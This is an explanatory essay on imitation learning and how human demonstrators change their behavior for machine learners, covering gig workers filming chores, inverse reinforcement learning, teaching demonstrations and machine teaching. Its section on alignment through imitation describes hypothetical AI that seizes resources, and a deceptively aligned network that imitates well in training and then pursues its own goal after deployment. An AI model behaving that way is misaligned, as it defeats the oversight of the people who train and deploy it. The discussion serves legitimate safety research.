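# How people change their behavior so that machines can imitate them

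## What imitation learning assumes about the person being copied

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine on examples of someone performing a task. Engineers use it when a behavior is easier to show than to define with rules or a score. They have applied it to self-driving cars, helicopters and robot arms. Training a language model to continue text that people wrote follows the same pattern. The methods treat the examples as samples of how the person acts, but a person who knows about the machine may act differently because of it.

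Most people who make their bed after a long shift just pull the sheet straight. MIT Technology Review's *The gig workers who are training humanoid robots at home* (2026) describes a medical student in Nigeria, under the pseudonym Zeus, who makes his bed for Micro1, a company that sells recordings of housework to robot makers. Zeus turns on a ring light, straps an iPhone to his forehead, raises his hands in front of him and spreads the sheet slowly and carefully, so that his hands stay in the frame. Micro1 asks for both visible hands and natural speed, but these requirements conflict when the camera is on the worker's forehead, and a robot that learns from the video will learn to make the bed slowly.

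Zeus is a demonstrator, a person whose behavior a machine copies or learns from (technical papers usually write "expert"). The learner is the machine trained on that behavior. Demonstrator adaptation is any change a demonstrator makes, knowingly or not, because a machine is learning from the behavior. How much harm or good the change does depends on how the learner uses the recording, and there are two main approaches.

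### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

Both approaches produce a policy, a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each situation. They differ in whether they derive it from a reward function, which expresses goals and penalties by assigning a number to each action in each situation.

Suppose a person carries a full mug from the kitchen counter to a table. The direct route takes three steps but crosses a rug. The person walks around the rug instead, which takes five steps.

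Behavioral cloning uses a recording of a demonstrator to train a policy that predicts the person's next action in a given situation. An engineer divides the recording into pairs of a situation (where the person stands) and the action that followed (a step left, a step forward). A training program then searches a set of candidate policies for one that gives the recorded actions high probability, typically by minimizing the sum of −log π(a | s) over the pairs, where π(a | s) is the probability that policy π gives to action a in situation s. After training, the robot takes the action that the policy predicts for its current situation. The procedure does not represent the person's goals, such as reaching a table or not spilling coffee.

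Imitation learning requires little of the demonstrator. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows the demonstrator's policy to be arbitrary, so the person need not be good at the task. It does assume that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates the learner can choose from. That assumption fails if the person can do things that the machine cannot, or acts on information that the learner never receives (an observation mismatch). The paper also assumes that the demonstrator, while being recorded, follows the policy that the learner should acquire. Demonstrator adaptation can violate this assumption. If people carry a mug one way for a camera and another way for a guest, behavioral cloning teaches the robot to carry it the way they do for the camera.

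Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recording to infer the reward function that the behavior serves. One common form starts with candidate reward functions. For example, candidate A only subtracts one point per step, while candidate B also subtracts four points for crossing the rug. Under A, the direct route scores −3 and the detour −5; under B, the direct route scores −7 and the detour still −5. The method also requires a model of how people choose, usually one in which the probability of a route is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so that people mostly take the higher-scoring route but sometimes err. The detour then has a probability of about 0.12 under A and 0.88 under B. Seeing it once multiplies the odds in favor of B by about 7.4, and seeing it twice by about 55. Finally, the program computes a policy that scores well on the inferred reward function.

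The reward function carries over to new places. In another kitchen, with the rug by the window, the cloned policy has little to guide it, while a robot with reward function B still steers around the rug. But inverse reinforcement learning makes a stronger assumption about the person, that they picked the route for what it achieves in the task. If the demonstrator went around the rug only because the phone's camera loses the mug against its pattern, behavioral cloning copies a pointless detour in one kitchen. Inverse reinforcement learning gives odds of 7.4 to 1 that the person is averse to rugs, which they are not, and the robot then avoids rugs in every house it enters.

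### Small errors over a long task

Behavioral cloning has a further weakness, which appears even when the demonstrator changes nothing. The training pairs come only from situations that the demonstrator got into. A robot that drifts a little off the demonstrator's path reaches a situation missing from the recording, where its next prediction is worse, and so it drifts further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a policy errs with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over a task of T steps. Roughly, each of the T steps carries a chance ε of leading to an unfamiliar situation, after which all the remaining steps, up to T of them, may go wrong. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the policy would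 average 0.1 mistakes per run if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, but the bound allows as many as 10.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The demonstrator first performs the task, and the engineers train a policy on the recording, as in behavioral cloning. Then the learner acts, though the demonstrator may make some of the decisions in early rounds. For every situation that comes up, the demonstrator supplies the action he or she would have taken. The engineers add these corrections to all the earlier data, so that the data include the difficult situations the learner typically gets into and how to respond to them. They train a new policy on all the data and repeat the process, then keep whichever policy does best on a validation test.

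After enough rounds, the learner's total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. If a wrong action only spills a few drops, u is small, but if it can shatter the mug, u may be as large as T, and the advantage over behavioral cloning disappears. Ross and colleagues tested the algorithm on a kart-racing game with a human demonstrator and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the demonstrator, and it outperformed earlier methods on both.

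More recent theory is more favorable to plain cloning. Foster and colleagues show that if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses one policy throughout the task, the error of behavioral cloning need grow only in proportion to T. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that keeps asking the demonstrator can do better. But people don't always act the same way in the same situation, and when a demonstrator's choices vary at random, the error can again grow quadratically. In the experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the demonstrator was a trained program.

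All of this mathematics treats the demonstrator as a fixed function from situations to actions. That assumption is somewhat harder to meet in DAgger, where the person tells a machine how to carry a mug instead of carrying it themselves. The machine may already have tilted the mug, and the guarantee holds only if the person's answer matches what they would have done with the mug in hand.

Commercial recording can also remove the examples of recovering from mistakes that a learner needs. *AI robots' 'physical' education* (Christopher, 2025) follows Naveen Kumar, an engineering graduate in southern India who folds hand towels hundreds of times with a camera on his forehead. Kumar must pick up each towel with his right hand, shake it out with both, fold it three times and place it in the left corner of the desk. If he misses a step or takes more than a minute, he starts over. His team sometimes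 deletes 150 or 200 videos over small slips. A learner that gets only the clean folds has no example of anyone fixing a bad one. Ali Ansari, the chief executive of Micro1, however, told MIT Technology Review that clumsy movements can help teach robots what not to do.

### The hope behind alignment through imitation

Some researchers also hope to make powerful AI safe by having it copy people. The usual worry is that a system will skillfully pursue a goal that its designers specified slightly wrong. Alignment through imitation is the proposal to avoid this by training the system to act as a person would, so that a good copy does nothing the person would not do. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, an online post, argues that this approach could also help with research. A faithful simulation of a human could run faster as computers improve, and people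 would have good reason to trust it to align later systems. The post concedes that somebody would still have to work out how such a simulation could safely improve itself.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the most developed defense of imitation learning in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that a machine that took control and then let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few who did would accept human extinction. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well, so anyone who expects one to cause extinction must explain carefully how the training goes wrong. Cohen and Hutter examine six such explanations.

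David Krueger argued in 2019 that "accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X the way a human would". Because learning algorithms tend to favor simple explanations, a learner might explain some human actions as the best possible means to X. It would then pursue X in the best possible way itself, which could include seizing every available resource. Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to explain its whole dataset, and that a model in which people always act like people is simpler than one in which they act like perfect optimizers in a few special contexts. They add that no human action, not even agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, looks like the output of a planner that would take over the world to be on the safe side.

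The reply is strong for an ideal learner that weighs complete explanations against all the data. But neural networks learn in stages, and a network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits and lazy habits of human planning, which would leave a dangerous interval. Cohen and Hutter expect training to correct such a near miss, since it rewards explanations for fitting the data, not for resembling one that does. Their argument is convincing about the end of training but less so about every point before it.

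They adapt another of the six from a 2019 paper on deceptive alignment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Here, part of the trained network has its own goal. This part works out that it is in training and that the training process would alter it if it imitated people poorly. It therefore imitates them well until deployment, then pursues its own goal. Good performance in training would not be evidence that the network lacks such a part.

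Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, and that nobody has shown they transfer to imitation. A part of a network that exists because it helps predict human actions also needs no beliefs about a world that continues after the prediction. During training, the scheming part would affect the output only by approving whatever the human-imitating part computes. A constant could do the same, they write, so training should gradually replace the scheming part with one. They do not call the argument conclusive, because it depends on how engineers build the network, and networks that reuse the same parameters for several purposes complicate it.

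The argument also relies on the premise that nobody has taken control of humanity, but nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do with that ability. The argument is most reliable for a copy whose abilities stay close to those of the people it copies.

The safety case for imitation applies to purely predictive language models, and only indirectly to the products developers build from them. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitation learners with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which they consider a real extinction risk. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) classes the leading language models as reinforcement learners, because developers start with a purely predictive model, train it further for reward, and penalize it for straying too far from the original predictions.

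### Which behavior the machine copies

Even a pure imitator has only recorded behavior to learn from, and people who know that a machine will copy them may not behave as they ordinarily would. They can change how they do a task, which tasks they show, and what they appear to value. Copying someone who makes a bed slowly brings nobody closer to extinction, because the behavior is still human. But alignment through imitation is also meant to produce a machine that acts as a person ordinarily would, and the machine may not learn this from altered behavior.

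Zeus and Kumar both changed how they did a task without changing its goal. Zeus slowed his hands against his instructions, while Kumar folded according to a script his client imposed. Copying such changes usually produces a robot with odd habits, but inverse reinforcement learning can produce something worse, as in the rug example.

The choice of tasks is harder to detect afterward, because each video may be natural. Micro1 has about 4,000 people filming in 71 countries, and according to Yang, in MIT Technology Review's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, the company encourages them to record whatever they would want a robot to do for them. That favors chores people want to be rid of. Space also limits what people record. Zeus, in a small studio, films little besides ironing. Arjun, a tutor in Delhi who appears in the same story, spends an hour on each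 15-minute video because he has to think up new chores, and he keeps his two-year-old daughter out of the frame. His recordings will therefore not show what a careful adult does when a toddler wanders into the room, which is when people would most want a household robot to act like him.

People can appear to have different values on camera even when the task stays the same. Micro1 rejects videos that show unsafe methods, and Aaron Prather, a roboticist at the standards organization ASTM International, observes that what people do at home is not always safe. Someone who normally digs toast out of the toaster with a knife therefore has good reason to unplug it first when filming. A system learning from that video would infer that the person is more cautious than they are. That caution is an improvement when using a toaster, but it is less clear how it will affect a machine's behavior in situations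 where the demonstrator never had to show any.

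## Choosing actions that reveal the goal

People change what they do when someone is trying to learn from them. A cook who has handled raw chicken will wash their hands before continuing. If a beginner is there to learn, the cook may make sure the beginner sees the handwashing, to teach them that raw meat must not touch other food. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to distinguish doing a task from showing someone how to do it. Showing produces a teaching demonstration, which is behavior chosen to inform the learner.

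Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person is only doing the task. Someone who is showing the task to a learner violates that assumption, but the recording may contain more information about the goal. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how showing differs from doing, and whether a standard algorithm can benefit from showing.

### How a teacher chooses a path

Their model starts with a person who only does the task, adds an observer who watches that person, and ends with a teacher who thinks about the observer.

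The person doing the task knows the reward function R. For each action a in each situation s, Q(s, a) is the total reward the person gets by taking a and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The person favors actions with a high Q but sometimes errs. The probability of a whole path j is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

Doing(j | R) = product over all steps of [ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ) ]

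The sum runs over every action a′ available in s. The number λ sets how often the person errs. When λ is near zero, they almost always take the best action, and when it is very large, they act almost at random.

The observer sees the path but does not know R. They compare candidate reward functions as in the rug example, by Bayes' rule, starting with all of them equally likely:

Observing(R | j) = Doing(j | R) / Σ Doing(j | R′)

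The teacher, who knows R, then chooses a path according to how strongly it would make the observer believe in R:

Showing(j | R) = Observing(R | j)^α / Σ Observing(R | j′)^α

If α is 0, the teacher picks paths at random. If α is 1, the probability of picking a path is proportional to how strongly the observer would then believe in the true goal. As α grows, the teacher increasingly picks the most convincing path. The observer in this model is a literal learner, who assumes the teacher is just doing the task. A teaching-aware learner would also consider why the teacher chose that path.

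Ho and colleagues prove the main consequence on a grid three squares wide and two high. The demonstrator starts in the middle of the bottom row, with goal X in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right. The demonstrator can reach either goal in two moves, by going sideways and then up (the outer path) or up and then sideways (the inner path). On the inner path to X, the first move would also suit someone heading for Y.

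The table works this through with assumed probabilities for the first two columns.

| Path | Doing, if the goal is X | Doing, if the goal is Y | Observer's belief in X | Showing X, α = 1 | Showing X, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, outer | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| X, inner | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Y, inner | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.08 | under 0.001 |
| Y, outer | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |

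A person who is only doing the task has no preference between the two paths to X. After the outer path, the observer's belief in X is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.01), or about 0.98. After the inner path, it is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.09), or about 0.83. Raising both to the tenth power gives odds of about five to one, so the teacher takes the outer path 83% of the time. With α at 1, the teacher ends up at the wrong goal about one time in eleven.

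The outer path is better only because of what a person heading for Y might have done, so a teacher has to guess which alternatives the observer is considering. The cook draws attention to the washing because a beginner might think it's optional. A robot might be just as unsure whether the color of the towel matters, but few cooks would think to rule that out.

The formula for showing has no term for effort. If a long path and a short one leave the observer equally sure, the teacher is equally likely to take either. When extra steps carry almost no penalty, the model predicts that the teacher will loop back to a square to repeat a revealing move. The researchers limit path length and leave out any path that a person doing the task would almost never take.

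### What people did when they were showing

For the first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped one because of missing data. Everyone practiced on a grid with three possible goals. After that, the researchers told them on each trial which goal held the reward. People in the Do group earned a bonus for reaching it. People in the Show group earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who did not know where the reward was, did after seeing their moves.

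People in the Show group chose routes that revealed their goal, even though anyone watching would know the goal once they reached it. For one goal, going up and then right was clearer than going right and then up, because moving right first also fitted a different goal. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the Show group took the revealing route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, against 1.05 for the Do group. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but the Show group zigzagged more often on it (0.83 trials against 0.26). Ho and colleagues suggest that the people who zigzagged were trying to signal a direct line to the goal, a guess they made after seeing the data.

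The second experiment used a task in which showing could teach more. Sixty new participants, 58 of whom provided complete data, crossed a grid of colored tiles to reach a yellow goal. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe or dangerous, which made eight possible sets of rules. Participants lost two points each time they stepped on a dangerous tile. After they had practiced with all eight sets, the researchers told them which colors were safe, and they crossed the grid again. The Do group just earned points. The Show group earned points too, but the researchers told each participant that another person would watch their path and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count toward the participant's bonus.

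The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group visited a greater variety of safe colors and stayed on colored tiles when they could have used white ones. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the Do group. A straight walk over white tiles leaves an observer unsure whether orange is safe. But if someone crosses orange, then blue, then orange again, and never touches purple, the observer has good evidence about every color.

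Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard program for inverse reinforcement learning. The program treats the person as only doing the task and adjusts a value for each tile color to make the paths as probable as possible. It recovered the true rewards better from the Show group's paths than from the Do group's. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) later reused these data to compare robot learners that treat the person as only doing the task with ones that treat the person as teaching.

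The researchers probably helped the program by not letting it give a positive value to any tile except the goal. Without that limit, a literal learner could watch someone circle back to an orange tile and infer that the person likes orange tiles. Behavioral cloning has no such protection, so a robot trained that way on the Show group's recordings would wander over the safe colors every time, even though it had nobody to teach.

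The instructions in both experiments described the learner as a person. The results therefore show how people teach other people and that a program can use the outcome, but not that someone would make the same effort for a robot.

NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Showing versus doing* (2016), published reviews of an earlier draft that raised other doubts. One reviewer found the comparison between the model and human behavior mostly qualitative. Another pointed out that long paths over safe tiles were not a sacrifice, because they earned exactly as many points as short ones. A third asked whether the Show group might simply have behaved more randomly. The published paper answers this last question fairly well, because the teaching model fitted the Show group better than a model of ordinary performance that was allowed to be as random as it needed to be. But the groups earned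 about the same number of points, so the experiment doesn't show how much showing people would do if it lost them points.

### Pauses, repetition and exaggeration

An adult who shows a child how to tie a shoe slows down, stops at certain points, exaggerates the movements and repeats the important ones. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) explains these changes by analogy with language. If a friend says they ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator, the listener assumes the friend chose those words to be informative and infers that some is left, although the words would still be true if none were. Similarly, a pause halfway through a knot doesn't help tie it, so the child can take it as a sign that this step matters. The child can draw that conclusion only if both understand that the adult is trying to convey something.

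The new model gives the demonstrator both instrumental goals, which concern the world, such as a tied shoe, and belief-directed goals, which concern the observer, such as a child who knows how to tie one. The demonstrator plans for both at once, predicting what each action will do to the lace and what it will lead the child to believe. The demonstrator therefore weighs a revealing detour against the points or time it loses, which the earlier formula left out.

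The paper reanalyzes the tile experiment with this model, person by person. Adding belief-directed goals significantly improved the fit for the Show group (p < 10⁻³⁹) but not for the Do group (p = 0.15).

A new set of participants then watched the 464 recorded paths and judged which colors were safe. The researchers told only some of them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Watching a path from the Show group multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 1.5, while knowing that the demonstrator meant to communicate multiplied them by only about 1.14. Most of the benefit therefore came from the demonstrator's choice of path, which helped even people who had not been told to look for a message. This is encouraging for using teaching demonstrations with ordinary algorithms, at least on small grids where the observer knows in advance that only three colors are in question.

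In another experiment, demonstrators lost one point for each step and ten for each red tile, so using extra moves to teach lowered their score. Green "jumper" tiles could sometimes carry a person over a dangerous tile. A demonstrator could reveal how a jumper worked by making needless jumps. They could also attempt a risky jump, which would show an observer what they expected to happen even if the jump failed. Similarly, someone with a cheap can opener can teach by making the right motions clearly, even if the can does not open. Only the full model, in which the demonstrator reasons about an observer who infers intentions, predicted what people did. This partly answers the reviewers' point about detours that carried no penalty.

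Ho and colleagues also note that showing is useful when the learner has to apply the lesson somewhere else. If the learner only needs to repeat the task in the same place, it is best to do the task well and let the learner copy every move. Someone recording for behavioral cloning in a fixed setting should therefore leave out the pauses and flourishes, while someone recording for inverse reinforcement learning may want to keep them. But a worker who films chores for a data company may not know which method a robot maker will use on the video.

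### Movements that give away their target

The tile grids reduce behavior to single steps, but roboticists have studied the same conflict in the continuous movement of an arm. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties that people tend to confuse. Movement is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer its goal. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Similarly, friends would expect a diary to be in its owner's usual scrawl, but they may struggle to read it.

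Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the formulas. They assume that the observer expects efficient movement, and they write C for the cost of a path, which could be its length. A path becomes exponentially less predictable as it becomes more costly:

Predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

For legibility, let S be the starting point, Q the hand's current position and V(Q, G) the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to goal G. The observer's belief in each goal is then

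P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S to Q) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

The fraction compares the cost of reaching G by way of the observed movement with the cost of the best route from the start. Legibility is the belief in the true goal, averaged over the whole movement, with more weight on the early parts:

Legibility(path) = ∫ P(G | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement.

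Suppose that two bottles stand ten units from a robot's hand and about three units apart, and that a path's cost is its length. The robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle. Halfway along the straight line to it, the hand is 5 units from the right bottle and 5.5 from the left. An observer who initially thought both bottles equally likely now gives the right one a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62. If the hand swings out to the right instead, it might at some point be 5.2 units from the right bottle and 7 from the left, which raises the probability to 0.86. The whole path is then at least 12% longer than the straight one, and its predictability is at most about 30% of the straight path's.

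Dragan and Srinivasa tested the two properties on 432 people, recruited online, with videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot named HERB and a human. Some participants drew the path they expected and rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew which object the hand was reaching for. On a measure that combined speed with accuracy, the exaggerated paths scored 6.75 and the straight paths 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The straight paths matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The five people in a follow-up expected HERB to move in different ways and gave different reasons, such as its hand being too big to avoid the other object. All these effects were small. Exaggeration helped least for the human, possibly because people know human movement so well that anything slightly odd makes them hesitate.

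Exaggeration also has a limit. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, the researchers let the dot stray further and further from the efficient path. Legibility rose at first and then leveled off. A follow-up showed 90 people only the first half of the movement. Those who saw the most extreme path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object. The formula does not predict this because it covers only a fixed list of goals, while a human observer can decide that none of them is right.

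In all of this research, a robot moves and a person watches, and the same is true of most current work. Goyal (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, studied robots that meet pedestrians in hallways. The 45 participants walked more smoothly when the robot made clear which side it would pass on than when it made its destination clear. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that helps a user steer it and moves so that the user can see which goal it has inferred. In physical trials, this reduced users' effort by 27%.

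People move in ways that make their goals clear to one another. The review article *Joint Action* describes experiments in which a leader knew the target of a shared task and a follower did not. Leaders lifted their hands higher than necessary, or exaggerated the height of the wrist and the opening of the grip, so that followers could tell where they were going. In *Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action*, people who meant to cooperate signaled mainly by staying longer on the target key. According to *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing*, such deliberate changes are most prominent in teaching and demonstration.

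The evidence that people do the same for robots is much thinner. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* relies on experiments with pairs of people and says only that such signals could plausibly have similar effects between a person and a robot. The closest experiment is in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020), which concerns assistive robots for people with severe motor impairments. Users switch between control modes that move the robot in different ways. Gopinath and Argall's program selects the mode in which the user's movement will reveal the most about the intended goal. In a pilot with eight people, this reduced the number of button presses. The result suggests that legible human movement helps a robot, but it is not evidence that people would make their movement legible themselves, because the program did that for them.

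People are likely to move less legibly for robots than for other people, because legible movement depends on guessing well what the observer will infer. A leader in a joint task has had a lifetime of practice at guessing this about other people. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, point out that someone teaching a robot typically cannot see what it already knows. The teacher may lift a cup emphatically to show which cup they mean, while the robot is unsure how tightly to hold it.

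### Showing compared with telling

Even between people, a demonstration can leave out a lot. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) paired people online in a game where a learner had eight seconds to steer a character around a screen and collect objects. An object's shape determined whether it was good (circles), worthless (triangles) or bad (squares), and its color determined how good or bad. For half of the players, pink circles were worth the most. After each of ten rounds, a teacher who knew the values either sent the learner chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched.

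When teachers could see what learners saw, telling and showing led to almost the same final scores, 100 and 98 on average, but the learners had learned different things. Those who watched demonstrations came to favor circles in general. Only those who received messages from a teacher with the full view gave the right weight to pink circles. A teacher who types "pink circles" names the combination, but a learner who sees a teacher collect a pink circle has to work out whether the reason was the color, the shape or both.

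Demonstrations worked much better than chat when teacher and learner saw different things. In some pairs, the teacher saw only the value of each object, not its color or shape. Learners who got chat messages from these teachers averaged 59 points, the same as people who played without a teacher, while learners who watched demonstrations averaged 105. Those watching could still see which objects the teacher went for and connect them to the colors and shapes on their own screens. A robot whose sensors differ from human eyes might benefit from demonstrations for the same reason, if it can perceive some feature that correlates with what the person is responding to.

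Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, varied how complicated the rule was. Objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. In the easiest version, one feature determined which objects were good, so all blue objects might be good. Harder versions combined features, so solid pink and hollow blue objects might be good and the rest bad. Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners understood the rule better when teachers used language, and this advantage grew as the rule got more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer too simple a rule. If the teacher picked up mostly triangles, these learners might conclude that all triangles were good and everything else was bad.

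These games also suggest that people don't always choose actions to teach. In the second experiment of the 2023 paper, 75% of the demonstrations (1,078 of 1,430) simply earned the highest possible score. In the 2020 game, teachers knew that their own score would not count, so they could have picked up a bad object to teach the learner something. Most played for the best score anyway, and their lower-scoring rounds showed no clear teaching strategy.

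The results may differ from those of the tile experiment because the tasks differ. An efficient walk to the yellow goal could avoid most of the colors, so a person who wanted to inform an observer had to take a longer route. In the collecting game, eight seconds of good play already involved a series of informative choices and left little time for anything else. People may therefore add teaching behavior mainly when ordinary performance would leave an obvious gap in what the observer could learn. If so, a recording of a busy task may be close to ordinary behavior even when the demonstrator wants to teach.

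But the demonstrator may not notice the gap. When the rule was moderately complex, teachers who gave demonstrations rated the 2023 game as easy, while the learners who watched them rated it as hard. Someone can easily put every glass on the top shelf except the one a toddler uses, and may not realize that the robot has learned only about the top shelf.

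## Choosing which examples to give, and how well people do it

Besides deciding how to make each movement, a demonstrator has to choose which examples to give, such as whether to include the toddler's glass. Researchers study this choice under the name machine teaching. In ordinary machine learning, a program receives examples and searches for a model that fits them. In machine teaching, as Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) define it in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, the teacher already has a target model in mind and knows how the learner turns examples into a model. The teacher then looks for the cheapest set of examples that gets the learner to the target:

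minimize Cost(D), subject to Risk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ = Learn(D)

D is the set of examples, and Cost usually counts them. Learn is the learner's algorithm, θ̂ is the model it produces from D, and Risk measures how far that model falls short of what the teacher wanted. The teacher accepts a shortfall of up to ε.

### Two plants instead of a thousand

Suppose houseplants below a certain height belong on the windowsill and taller ones on the floor. The limit could be anywhere between zero and one meter, and the robot should learn it to within a millimeter. It always places the limit between the tallest plant it has seen on the windowsill and the shortest it has seen on the floor.

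If the owner puts away plants of random heights, the robot needs to see about 1,000 of them, because few are close to the limit. If the robot can pick a height and ask where a plant that tall goes, each answer halves the remaining range, so about ten questions are enough. An owner who knows that the limit is 400 millimeters can show the robot just two plants, one slightly under the limit and one slightly over. These two examples can give any precision if the plants are close enough in height.

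A target's teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that identifies it. The teaching dimension of a class of targets is the number needed for the hardest one. In the plant problem, it is two.

The two plants are useful for teaching, but they aren't representative of houseplants in general. A robot that also used them to estimate the usual height of houseplants would conclude that nearly all are 40 centimeters tall. Examples chosen for teaching are therefore a problem for alignment through imitation, which relies on recordings of what people ordinarily do.

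The best examples also depend on the learner's algorithm. Suppose that plants need 2 deciliters of water per liter of soil, and the owner waters a single one-liter pot in front of the robot. If the robot uses ordinary least squares, which picks the rate that best fits the data, the owner can teach it the right rate by pouring 2 deciliters. Ridge regression also penalizes high rates, to limit overfitting when there are few examples. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot would learn a rate of 2/(1 + 1), or 1 deciliter per liter, which is half of what the plants need. The owner would have to pour 4 deciliters to teach it the right rate. In general, for a pot of size x, a true rate θ and a penalty weight λ, the right amount to pour is θx + λθ/x.

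A demonstrator may therefore have to perform a task incorrectly for the robot to learn it correctly. The size of the error needed depends on a setting inside the learner that few owners would know about. A least-squares robot given the same demonstration would overwater the plants.

### What a demonstration rules out

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) uses a grid with mud on it to teach people how a delivery robot makes decisions. A similar grid can illustrate what a robot learns from a person by inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the person loses 1 point for each step and w more points for entering a muddy square. The person knows w and always takes the route that loses the fewest points. The robot is given the rules but not w. From each demonstration, it can rule out every value of w for which another route would have lost fewer points.

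On the first trip, the person takes two extra steps to avoid a muddy square. Crossing it would have counted as w extra steps, so w must be at least 2. On the second trip, the way around is four steps longer, and the person walks through the mud, so w is at most 4. On the third trip, the person crosses open floor with no mud nearby. That route would be best whatever the value of w, so the robot learns nothing about w from this walk or from any number of others like it.

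The robot may not need to know w any more precisely. On a square grid, two routes between the same points always differ by an even number of steps. If only one muddy square is in the way, any w between 2 and 4 makes the robot accept a two-step detour but not a four-step one. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy's behavioral equivalence class as the set of reward functions under which that policy is best. A teacher only has to lead the learner to a reward function in that set.

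But a different room can make the exact value matter again. If two muddy squares lie in a row and the way around is six steps longer, a robot that learned a w of 2.5 will walk through the mud, while one that learned 3.5 will go around. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave this ambiguity. So their teaching program first chooses environments that rule out different reward functions, then chooses what to show in each. In simulations, the resulting reward functions worked better in new environments than those from uniform teaching with the same amount of feedback. For Zeus, another video of the same small studio may therefore add little.

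Larian and colleagues also compared demonstrations with other kinds of feedback. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function the most, because each one shows that the chosen actions were at least as good as all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, asking the person which of two routes was better was more informative, since these comparisons can include routes a good demonstrator would never take.

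### Programs that choose demonstrations

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced a program that chooses demonstrations by how many candidate reward functions they rule out. The program first draws many candidates at random. For each possible starting point, it works out the best route and counts how many candidates that route would eliminate. It picks the starting point whose route eliminates the most, then repeats the process with the remaining candidates.

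If the candidates for w are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the trip through the mud eliminates 60% of them, the two-step detour 20%, and the walk over open floor none. The program would pick the trip through the mud first and the detour second. A set of demonstrations chosen one at a time in this way eliminates at least 63% as many candidates as the best possible set of the same size.

The program tends to pick starting points from which two options are almost equally good, since the choice between them shows how the person weighs one drawback against another. Cakmak and Lopes tested it on four small navigation tasks. To do equally well, learners needed about 16 times as many demonstrations from random starting points as from those the program picked on two of the tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two.

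Brown and Niekum found that this program often stops too early. It measures progress by the share of candidate reward functions left, but even a small share can include some that lead to bad behavior. Ties between actions can also make it stop too early. If a demonstrator shows two equally good actions from the same square, the learner can conclude that their values are exactly equal. When a reward function has several unknown weights, the candidates that satisfy an exact equation make up a share of zero, just as an infinitely thin sheet takes up no volume, so the program stops even though many different reward functions can remain.

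Their own program, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works directly with inequalities such as w ≥ 2. It computes the best policy for the true reward function and lists every inequality that this policy implies. It then deletes the redundant ones, such as w ≤ 6 when w ≤ 4 is also listed. Next, it generates demonstrations from every starting point and notes which inequalities each would reveal. It keeps picking the demonstration that reveals the most missing inequalities until none are missing.

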